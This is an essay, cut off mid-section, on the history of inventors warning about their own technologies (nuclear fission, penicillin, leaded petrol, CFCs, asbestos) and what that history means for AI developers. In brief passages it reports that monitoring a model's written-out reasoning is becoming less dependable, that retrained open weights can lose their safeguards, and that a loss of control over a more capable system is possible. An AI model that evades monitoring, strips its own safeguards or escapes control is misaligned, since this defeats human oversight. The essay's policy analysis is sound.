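# Creators who came to fear their own technologies, and what their history suggests for AI developers

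## What is a general-purpose technology, and why is it hard to control after release?

Several leading AI developers say publicly that they fear where the technology is heading, while their companies keep building and selling it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what is right by human standards, well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. In the same essay, he also wrote that OpenAI is working to build an automated AI researcher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for AI to improve more slowly. Makers of earlier technologies also came to fear what they had made, and the history of their warnings is the closest thing to evidence on how much weight such fears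 deserve. How much of that history applies to AI depends first on what kind of technology AI is.

### The three criteria

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it ends up in use nearly everywhere and changes the activities it is used in. The usual test is a set of three criteria that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them in *General Purpose Technologies* (2003), the technology should spread to most sectors of the economy (pervasiveness), keep getting better and so keep cutting costs for its users (improvement), and help people invent other products and processes (innovation spawning). They add that most technologies do each of these things to some degree, so there is no sharp line between general-purpose technologies and others.

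They measured electricity and computing in the United States. They date the electrical era from 1894, about when the first hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls started up. Electric motors then supplied roughly one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. By 1929 nearly seventy percent of households had electric service, and electric power had spread very evenly across manufacturing industries. Computing, which they date from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, spread more slowly and less evenly. A few sectors had put more than five percent of their capital into computers and software by 1975, while others hardly began before 1985. But the price of computing fell at least a hundred times as fast as the price of electricity had, and patents and trademarks increased far more than they had in the electrical era. Electricity therefore does better on how widely it spread,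 and computing does better on how much it improved and how much innovation it led to. Steam, which drove most manufacturing in the century before electricity, also qualifies as a general-purpose technology, although its rise and fall in American factories took only fifty or sixty years.

Growth in output per hour fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s and picked up only after 1915, as smaller motors and central power grids spread. Many early adopters had made only modest changes. Textile mills, for example, replaced the steam engine with one electric motor that turned the same shafts. The large effects of a general-purpose technology come when people rebuild their work around it, which may be decades after the invention.

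AI easily passes the test of improvement. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, says that within four years models went from barely writing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at leading AI companies. On innovation spawning, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, now do a growing share of that work, so the inventions AI is speeding up include new AI systems. Both accounts come from companies that sell AI. Pervasiveness is harder to judge this early, because electricity took a generation to show how widely it would be used. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) nonetheless places AI beside steam, electricity and computing, and that classification seems right.

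Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, not a general-purpose one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) explains that critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons stress this difference. Nuclear technology was in use at only a few sites between 1943 and 1951, and its economic value was unclear, according to a study excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Most biological techniques are not general-purpose either. Gene splicing, for example, matters a great deal in medicine and farming but very little in banking or rail transport. The examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) range from steam engines and the factory system to semiconductors and the internet, and include no nuclear or biological technologies.

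These cases still belong in the history because physicists and biologists saw a danger early, warned about it, and tried to address it, more deliberately than the builders of steam engines did. Their conduct is good evidence about what happens when creators warn of a danger, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can restrain a technology that every trade has come to use.

### The Collingridge dilemma

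The standard account of why such restraint is difficult comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. To avoid a technology's harms, somebody must know that they exist or are coming while it is still possible to change the technology enough to avoid them. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

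Collingridge's own example was the motor car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that people could easily have altered the design and use of cars in 1908, but could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the social changes cars would bring. Today the harms are well known, but change is hard. Collingridge called this difficulty entrenchment. Technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

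Britain's move to unleaded petrol illustrates what that involves. Autocar's *Throwback Thursday 1989* reports that only 11% of filling stations sold the new fuel by 1988. A year later, the motor industry's trade association estimated that about two-thirds of the country's 22 million cars and light commercial vehicles could run on it, leaving some seven million, mostly older designs, that could not. Removing one additive meant changing the country's pumps and waiting for much of its fleet to wear out.

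Lead also challenges the first half of the dilemma. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the problem in 1908. But Needleman and Gee record in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts publicly warned of the likely damage to health in 1925, when leaded petrol was first reaching American drivers in quantity. The phase-out began only in the 1970s, and ignorance cannot explain all of that fifty-year delay. Part of the explanation is who supplied the knowledge. Genus and Stirling recall what Collingridge's field calls the "Kehoe" problem, named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge thought such problems were common where a few experts dominate a subject and most of the funding for expertise goes to one side. If so, waiting for better knowledge is not a neutral policy, because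 the interests that form around a technology also influence what people find out about it.

Each of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology makes the dilemma worse. The more pervasive a technology is, the more other technologies depend on it, and the more deeply it becomes entrenched. When a technology keeps improving, what developers learn about this year's version may not hold for the next. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and reports that one of the company's main safety tools, reading a model's written-out reasoning, is becoming less dependable as models advance. Collingridge assumed that people would come to understand a technology over time, but with AI that understanding may come slowly, or only for models already out of date. When a technology helps others to invent, many of the harms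 will come from inventions that its creator never thought of.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reaches a similar view of AI through a different argument. It places AI among the "weakly defined technologies", single names that cover many activities with different risks. Rules for everything under such a name tend to cover too much or too little, and people can get around them with small technical changes.

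The same article contains the best objection to Collingridge: societies have controlled technologies' harms, although his dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. Industrial countries made cars cleaner after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Regulators failed in their first attempt or two, but the argument for control became more persuasive as traffic grew and engineers showed that cleaner engines worked. The chemistry of exhaust gases was also already familiar, which helped. New machines often do harm in well-understood ways, and the article finds that whether the mechanism of harm is newly discovered predicts delay in controlling it better than whether the technology is new.

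A technology can still be controlled even when it causes harm through a newly discovered mechanism. Chemists showed only in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. Countries responded with a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. In 2025, the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, reported that they had ended more than 99% of the production and consumption of the substances the treaty controls. The agency expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980s levels by the middle of this century.

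So late control is possible, but in both cases governments removed only an ingredient, and people kept their cars and refrigerators. Steam power did disappear from factories within a few decades, but that was because a better source of power replaced it, without any need for regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* states that letting the harm happen first and catching up later counts as success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. The lead and ozone cases met that condition tolerably well, despite considerable harm to health. Some of the harms that AI developers now describe, such as losing control of a system more capable than its makers, would not meet it.

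Because mistakes are certain and prediction is poor, Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover an error quickly and undo it at little expense. Croy points out that being able to correct mistakes takes money and time, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to invest in it. Croy's answer is that knowledge comes by degrees. Nobody in 1990 could predict everything that would follow from a switch to electric cars, but the consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the motor car had been in 1908. Some prediction is usually possible, and where it is weak, developers should at least keep some correctable options among those they pursue, which is a more modest demand than Collingridge's and easier to defend.

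### When a creator can warn

A creator who sees a danger in a technology can warn others before building it, after building it but before release, or after release. A technology is released once people outside the creator's control can use or copy it. These stages differ greatly in what the creator knows and what anyone can still do about the danger.

Before a technology is built, it is easy to stop, but there is little evidence about its dangers. Hatz recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret before any bomb existed. Biologists raised the alarm about gene splicing at a similarly early stage, in the early 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that this kind of research is unusually easy to halt because public bodies fund much of it and the researchers form small, close networks. Warnings at this stage are also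 the hardest to judge afterwards. If people take precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have worked, the danger may never have been real, or everyone may have been lucky.

Between building a technology and releasing it, the creator can test it and still holds every copy. At that point, the creator knows more about it than any outsider and has more control over it than at any later time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of an AI model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to withhold it if they notice signs of trouble. Competition makes withholding harder. Genus and Stirling count it among the obstacles Collingridge identified, because rivals who all picture the same future compete to get there first and stop looking at alternatives.

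Evidence of a technology's harms is strongest after release, because the people being harmed can report what is happening to them. But by then the creator is just one of many people trying to influence how it is used. The American proposals of 1946 to put atomic materials under an international authority came after the world had seen what the bomb did and governments had taken control of it.

The sequence is less clear with AI, because developers release one model while they train the next. Pachocki's warning came after OpenAI had released the models it was selling, but before it had built the much more capable ones that the warning mainly concerned. People who disagree about whether the warning came too late may therefore both be right, because they may have different models in mind.

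### Releases that can and cannot be undone

A creator's control over a technology after release depends on what users receive. A hosted AI model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a partner, and customers send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. The developer can therefore add a safeguard, restrict a use, or end access for everybody at once. Few creators in history have kept this much control. The builder of a steam engine lost it on delivery. An electricity company comes closer, since it can disconnect a customer, but it cannot take back the knowledge of how to build a generator.

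The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, as files anyone can download. People can run the model on their own machines, copy it, and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can take down the download page, but people keep the copies they already have. Makrehchi contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are released, with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex facilities.

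A published method is just as hard to recall, and sometimes a demonstration is enough to spread the idea. The greatest secret about the atomic bomb was that one could be made, and Hiroshima revealed it, according to a passage in AI Safety Fundamentals' collection. The United States passed a law in 1946 to keep the rest secret, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union, whose spies had already obtained information its scientists could use. Building a bomb also required highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Obtaining these materials was, and still is, the hardest step, and control over them outlasted control over the idea. A scarce input like this is a chokepoint, and Hatz notes that several proposals for governing AI focus on the supply of advanced chips as a possible chokepoint.

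Hosting a model does not make its release fully reversible either, because other companies learn that such a model can be built and may train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Pachocki says preventing distillation was a secondary reason OpenAI hid the written-out reasoning of its first reasoning model from users. Amodei's policy essay of June 2026, as quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, proposes that the release of frontier models, the most capable of their time, be "blocked or reversed" if they fail high safety standards. Both are workable for a hosted model, but reversing a release does little once people have downloaded the weights.

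People also come to depend on a technology, whether or not its developer can still shut it off. Fortune reported that several teams at OpenAI had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with problems, because agents now handled much of that work. If the company withdrew those agents, someone would have to resume the office hours.

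## Have creators warned about their own technologies before, and how often were such warnings right?

Before Pachocki and Amodei, other creators warned the public about their own technologies, and several described harms that later occurred. But nobody seems to have counted how many such warnings there were, or what share came true. A European study found that only four of 88 alleged false alarms were in fact false alarms, but it didn't measure how often creators' warnings came true. Most of the evidence about creators therefore comes from individual cases, which differ in when the creator spoke and what the creator stood to gain.

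### Four kinds of warning

Some creators foresee a danger before it exists. The physicist Leo Szilard worried about atomic bombs before anyone knew that uranium could be split, the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause on gene splicing while only a few laboratories could do it, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about automation when computers were still rare. Others raise the alarm after release, as Jennifer Doudna did about the gene-editing method she helped invent, Joseph Weizenbaum about people's reactions to his early chatbot, and Geoffrey Hinton about the neural networks he spent his career developing. Some regret a particular use of their technology, usually in war. Others warn about a rival's product, as Thomas Edison did when he attacked alternating current while selling direct current.

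Foresight and alarms raised after release can prove right or wrong, but remorse cannot, because it is a moral judgement about something that has already happened. A warning about a rival's product may be accurate, but the person giving it profits if the public believes it. These categories can overlap. Hinton, for example, spoke after chatbots had reached the public, but his gravest fears concern systems that nobody has built yet.

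*Examples of early action on risks* (AI Impacts, 2016) lists only four cases in which somebody acted at least fifteen years ahead against a danger that was novel, complicated to predict and of little concern to leading scientists. The remedy also had to be useful for little else, and there had to be few chances to learn from feedback. AI Impacts, a research group, chose these criteria because people had suggested that work on AI safety meets them. All four cases concern nuclear weapons. Three are Szilard's work, and the other is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells, who was not a physicist. The list could be short because few people try to head off distant dangers or because those who try usually fail, and AI Impacts did not settle which.

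### Joliot's chain reaction

Frédéric Joliot and Irène Joliot-Curie won the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making new radioactive elements. Early in 1934 they bombarded aluminium with alpha particles and noticed that it kept emitting positrons after they removed the source. The emission halved every three minutes. They had turned a little of the aluminium into radioactive phosphorus. The quantities were far too small to weigh, and the experiment endangered no one outside the laboratory.

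Joliot, who gave the second half of their lecture, *Conférence Nobel* (Joliot-Curie, 1935), ended it by predicting that researchers who could build and break elements at will would learn to produce explosive transmutations, true chain reactions. If these could spread through matter, they would release an enormous amount of usable energy. But if they spread to every element on the planet, the result would be a cataclysm. He suggested that this might be what happens when astronomers see a star flare up. He had no doubt that researchers would try to achieve the process anyway, and he hoped they would take the necessary precautions.

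Much of this was right. Other scientists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, three years later, and in 1945 American physicists set off an explosive chain reaction. But the catastrophe Joliot described did not happen, because fission chain reactions run only in a few heavy materials, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and do not spread to rock, air and sea. He did not mention the catastrophe that did happen, in which a government deliberately built such a device and dropped it on a city. He also could not say what precautions were necessary, because nobody yet knew which reaction to guard against. As Collingridge's dilemma predicts, the research would have been easy to stop in 1935, when there was no good reason to stop it.

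People also tend to remember the part of a prediction like this that came true. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *France and Fission*, the narrator introduces the lecture as a prediction that scientists would soon be able to harness the energy inside the atom, but leaves out the burning planet.

### Fleming and the underdosed patient

Alexander Fleming had much more evidence for his warning. By the time he gave his Nobel lecture in December 1945, American doctors had been using penicillin for about two years, and the first evidence of resistance was even older. According to *The Silent Pandemic*, the biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain had found a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 1940 that made an enzyme able to destroy penicillin. Two researchers in Boston documented further resistance in 1942.

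Near the end of *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), Fleming said that microbes could easily be made resistant in the laboratory with doses too weak to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in the body. He feared the day when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. He illustrated the danger with an imaginary Mr X, who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat. The surviving streptococci become resistant and spread to his wife, who develops pneumonia and dies after penicillin fails. Fleming held Mr X responsible for her death and advised, "If you use penicillin, use enough."

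He was right that resistance would spread from person to person and kill people who had never misused the drug. *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* cites an estimate of 4.71 million deaths associated with resistant bacteria in 2021, with a range of 4.23 to 5.19 million. This counts everyone whose resistant infection contributed to their death. An estimated 1.14 million of these deaths were attributable to resistance, meaning the patients would probably have lived if antibiotics had still worked on their infections. Both figures cover resistance to all antibiotics, not just penicillin.

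Last month the World Health Organization, still relying on the 2021 figures, warned of some 39 million deaths from drug-resistant infections between now and 2050 (*Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan against resistance, but only 42 fund, use and check theirs. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* cites a forecast of 1.91 million deaths a year attributable to resistance by 2050 if nothing changes. Among children under five, though, deaths from resistance fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, largely because of vaccination, infection control and better access to care.

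Newer counts suggest that the global models may underestimate deaths from drug resistance, at least in hospitals. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths as we thought* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries in which resistance accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than in the models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now estimates 50,800 US deaths a year from resistant infections, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026).

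Fleming's forecast has held up much better than his explanation. *Ethics and antibiotic resistance* points out that Mr X's story fits only a narrow set of situations. A streptococcal sore throat is not one of them, and the bacteria that cause it still respond to penicillin eighty years later.

Fleming's advice to "use enough" makes sense because dead bacteria cannot evolve. But according to *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, the speed at which resistance spreads depends on both how often resistant bacteria arise and how strongly the drug favours them. A heavy dose makes resistant bacteria arise less often, because fewer bacteria survive to mutate, but it favours them more strongly, because it kills the susceptible bacteria that would have competed with them. The same happens among the harmless bacteria elsewhere in the patient's body, so even a correct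 prescription adds some pressure towards resistance, and an unnecessary one adds it for no benefit. This is why the total volume of antibiotic use matters more than patients' carelessness. Farmers added to that volume by feeding antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster, a use Fleming did not mention.

In 1947, Britain restricted penicillin to prescription, which closed the route to resistance that Fleming had described, but resistance still spread. Doctors continued to tell patients to finish the course. *Ethics of Antibiotic Course Duration* finds that this advice is unsupported by evidence and may be harmful when the prescribed course is longer than the patient needs.

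Overuse is also only part of the explanation. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compared antibiotic use with resistance in more than 30 million bacterial samples from 114 countries. It estimated that 10% lower antibiotic use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, only about 3% of the attributable deaths in 2021 and half a percent of all deaths from bacterial disease. The study compares whole populations, so it cannot firmly establish cause, but it suggests that modest cuts in use will save a modest number of lives.

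Fleming's case should make people careful about what they take from a creator's warning. He knew penicillin as well as anyone alive and was right about the harm. But his explanation of its cause was mostly wrong, he based his remedy on that explanation, and both lasted partly because of his authority.

### Gatling, Nobel and regret over weapons

Neither Richard Gatling nor Alfred Nobel warned about his invention, though both often appear in discussions of inventors' consciences. Each expected his invention to do good because it was so destructive.

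*Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the blogger dynomight, quotes Gatling's reasoning that a gun letting one man do the fighting of a hundred would make large armies unnecessary, so fewer soldiers would face battle and disease. Gatling was looking back on how he came to invent the gun, so this may be partly a justification after the fact. The prediction was badly wrong. By the First World War, rapid-fire guns were standard equipment and the armies that faced them numbered in the millions. Gatling had assumed that governments wanted a fixed amount of fighting and would use fewer men to do it.

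Nobel held a more extreme version of the idea. In 1876 he met Bertha Kinsky, later the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, who brought up dynamite's military potential. As dynomight recounts, Nobel replied that dynamite was too weak, and that he wished he could make something destructive enough to make war impossible. Later he told a friend that war would stop at once if the weapon were bacteriological. He did act on a danger he could see, the fatal accidents around the world caused by nitroglycerin, the explosive he first sold. In 1867 he found that mixing it with a chalky earth made it vastly safer. The mixture was dynamite, which people used overwhelmingly for building and mining.

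Historians have not been able to verify the popular story that Alfred Nobel changed his mind about his work in 1888. After his brother Ludvig died, the story goes, a French newspaper mistakenly printed Alfred's obituary under a headline calling him a merchant of death, and the shock led him to leave his fortune to the prizes. The headline has no known original, and Nobel left no known statement linking an obituary to his will. The rest of his life doesn't look like a sudden conversion either. He had been thinking about war and peace since at least 1876, and in his later years he paid a retired Turkish diplomat to advise him on peace while also developing munitions, which he called "rather fiendish" but interesting as theoretical problems. The story is best left out of any list of creators who came to fear their work.

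Remorse that seems sincere is easier to find among people who watched others use their inventions. Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, wrote in 1904 that war would be the main practical use of airships. After the First World War he asked the League of Nations, without success, to ban aircraft as weapons, and offered 10,000 francs for the best essay supporting a ban. In 1932, when planes fought near his home in Brazil, he asked a friend why he had made an invention that turned into "a cursed weapon of war". Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle after seeing Soviet soldiers go into battle in 1941 with one rifle between three. At ninety-three he wrote of his "spiritual agony" over whether he was guilty of the deaths it had caused. By the time the two men expressed remorse, armies already had the weapons.

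### Makers who defended their products

Thomas Midgley had more reason for alarm than most of these men, but he reassured the public instead of warning it. In 1921, as an engineer at General Motors, he found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1923 Midgley took time off to recover from exposure to it. In October 1924, five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Midgley then washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters, breathed its vapour for about a minute and told them he was in no danger.

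The experts who warned against leaded petrol in 1925 were mostly physicians and scientists with no stake in it. Midgley lacked a reason to act on what he knew. General Motors had a cheap solution to a costly engineering problem, and most of the harm would fall on strangers who breathed the exhaust.

Creators can also stay silent because they have no evidence of harm, as Midgley did about his other great invention, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). He and his colleagues developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire, and the new gases were much safer in a kitchen. He died in 1944, thirty years before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, worked out what happens to CFCs after they escape into the air. The gases are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine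 atoms. Each atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Makers of the gases disputed the theory for years.

Someone other than the maker raised the alarm in each of these cases. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos in 1898, after a medical inspector examined the dust under a microscope and found particles as jagged as glass. Creators often know their product best but have no particular reason to study lungs, children's blood or the stratosphere. A society that listened only to creators' warnings would have missed all three hazards.

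### The selection problem

dynomight's list of inventors who regretted their inventions includes Gatling, Nobel, Santos-Dumont, Kalashnikov and Szilard, and every entry involves weapons. The list is not a random sample of inventors, so the pattern it suggests may not hold more widely. It cannot show how often creators become afraid, because those who never worried leave nothing to quote. Nor can it show how often the fear was justified, because people forget creators who worried about something that never happened.

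The second gap can distort estimates of how often creators' warnings were right. Suppose historians remember ten creators who gave warnings, all of which came true. That list would suggest such warnings are always right, even if creators also gave 490 forgotten warnings that came to nothing and so were right only one time in fifty.

One entry in dynomight's collection is more useful because it follows a group. Enthusiasts in Germany founded the Society for Space Travel in 1927 and built their own rockets. When the army offered them a contract in 1932, the members argued and then refused. The army hired several of the most talented members anyway, starting with nineteen-year-old Wernher von Braun, and by 1944 German rockets were falling on London and Antwerp. Of the founders, Max Valier died in an accident in 1930, Johannes Winkler joined the SS and worked on engines for military aircraft,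 and Willy Ley forged documents and fled to the United States. Of these three, a list of conscientious inventors would include only Ley. The society's refusal did not prevent the weapon, because the army needed only the people who were willing.

To learn how often warnings are right, researchers have to start with a set of warnings or hazards that they did not choose because they made good stories. The most ambitious attempts cover public warnings in general, most of which came from people who had not made the product.

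### The "Late lessons" reports

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of how governments had responded to warnings over the previous century. Specialists wrote its fourteen case studies around the same four questions: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what losses resulted from their action or inaction, and what future decision-makers could learn.

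Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists the fourteen subjects: fish stocks, medical radiation, benzene, asbestos, PCBs (industrial chemicals), CFCs and related gases, the pregnancy drug DES, antibiotics used to promote growth in animals, sulphur dioxide and acid rain, the petrol additive MTBE, pollution of the Great Lakes, the marine paint ingredient TBT, growth hormones in livestock, and mad cow disease. The most striking result is how long governments took to act.

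Asbestos is the worst of the well-documented examples. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's warning. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected it to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1977, three years after the warning about them, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol ten years later. Leaded petrol, which the agency covered in a later volume, falls in between, with a delay of about fifty years.

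These intervals depend on which dates we choose for the first warning and the first action. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931, so the delay before any response was about 33 years, not a hundred. The CFC delay may be longer than measured here because, as the European Environment Agency concedes, some people would argue that scientists missed important clues before 1974. Even on generous assumptions, two of the three delays lasted decades.

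The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added case studies on leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco smoke, the pesticide DDT and other hazards. It has twenty new case studies, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. The agency concluded from the historical health cases that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that the businesses responsible had been slow and sometimes obstructive.

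As the agency acknowledges, both volumes have the weakness that most of their case authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had worked for years to reduce workers' exposure to it. They knew their subjects thoroughly, but few were likely to conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

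The choice of cases matters more, because every hazard in the 2001 volume was one that authorities had treated as harmless and that later proved harmful. The cases can show how slowly governments respond to sound warnings, but not how many warnings are sound. The agency did look for mistaken warnings and asked industry representatives for examples. They pointed to a published collection of 25 health scares, but the agency reports that, on closer examination, even those who had recommended the collection did not think its half-dozen strongest cases were robust enough to use.

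### Four false alarms among 88

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner wrote the chapter to fill that gap, building on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone alleged that regulators had overreacted. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies, national agencies or, if there were none, individual scientists.

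In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity did not pose that risk. Their full list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
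| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm raised, but no regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In one of the four false alarms, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned in force, which it did not. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later judged that the mechanism does not apply to people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for nearly twenty years, although international reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat. The fourth, the swine flu campaign of 1976, was the only one that killed people.

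In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after vaccinating about 40 million people because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had 107 reports of the disease, including six deaths, and the rate was clearly higher among vaccinated people.

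Only two of the four cases, saccharin and food irradiation, involved limits on a product, and the product's creator did not give the warning in any of the four. The study therefore offers almost no direct evidence about creators. Hansen and Tickner concluded more broadly from it that false alarms are rare compared with neglected warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

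Four of the 88 alleged overreactions met a demanding definition of a false alarm. That share, under 5%, is not an error rate for the warnings, because 32 of the cases have no verdict yet and cannot be counted as correct warnings. Another 32 cases ended in a clear verdict of real risk or false alarm, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms.

Even that leaves out warnings that were wrong but led to no regulation. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, yet the claim does not count as a false alarm, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all eleven of the unregulated alarms were unfounded, 15 of 43 warnings would have been wrong, or about a third, up from one in eight when the eleven are left out. That share is too high, because the eleven include the warning about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure many women.

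The 88 cases came from people complaining about overreaction, so none of these fractions is the error rate of warnings in general. Many came from books and lists of exaggerated warnings, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Such sources would leave out warnings that everyone accepted, such as the one about the drug thalidomide, and mistaken warnings that nobody bothered to dispute.

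Critics also reject the verdicts themselves. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks as real. He wrote that they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values, and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify a non-existent risk as real, which would itself explain why the search found so few false alarms. The list gives this complaint some support, because its real risks include monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring that American regulators regard as generally safe.

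The Scientific Alliance, writing on Cambridge Network, objected that the definition excuses campaigners whenever regulators ignore them. The group also said it was indefensible to treat the safety of genetically modified crops as an open question. It wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner considered the MMR question open too. But its underlying point about the vaccine is sound. An unfounded warning can do harm even if no regulator acts on it, as happened when frightened parents believed the warning about MMR and left their children unprotected.

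Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try. Their claim that regulators seldom act against a danger later shown to be unreal holds up reasonably well, since even compilers hostile to it struggled to find clear examples. But the rarity of such mistakes does not show that precaution does little harm, because some mistakes are much more harmful than others. When the physician John Snow persuaded officials to remove the handle of a London water pump during the cholera outbreak of 1854, a mistake would at worst have annoyed the people who drank from it. The swine flu campaign followed the best scientific advice available, but it was a precaution against a danger that proved unreal, and people died as a result.

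Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, whose book is the subject of Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, studied a fairer sample of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had chosen them before anyone could know how most would end. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, so about four in ten were unfounded. That is roughly nine times the proportion that a careless reading of the 88 cases suggests. The sample is small, covers only disputes that became public, and is not limited to warnings from creators.

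Mazur also found that sound warnings were more likely than false ones to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from government officials or campaigners, and to appear when the news was not already full of other health scares. How loudly journalists or the people behind a warning promoted it was unrelated to whether it was true. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* turned the public against DDT. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, for readers who already had the thalidomide disaster and a false scare about cranberries in mind.

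## Who made steam power and electricity safer?

James Watt, whose firm sold low-pressure steam engines, warned that high-pressure ones would kill people. Some eighty years later, Thomas Edison gave a similar warning about alternating current while his company sold direct-current systems. Both men described real dangers, but the technologies they opposed spread anyway, killed many people, and then became much safer. Steam and electricity are the closest precedents for AI because both were general-purpose technologies that people adopted widely before anyone had their hazards under control.

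### How a boiler bursts

Steam pressure did little of the work in Watt's engines. A condenser turned the steam back into water, which left a near-vacuum on one side of the piston, and the pressure on the other side pushed the piston towards it. The *Life of Richard Trevithick*, by his son Francis, puts the vacuum's share at 14 pounds per square inch and the steam's at two or three. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish mining engineer, dropped the condenser and used steam at much higher pressure. In 1802 he ran a pumping engine at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire at 50 to 145 pounds per square inch.

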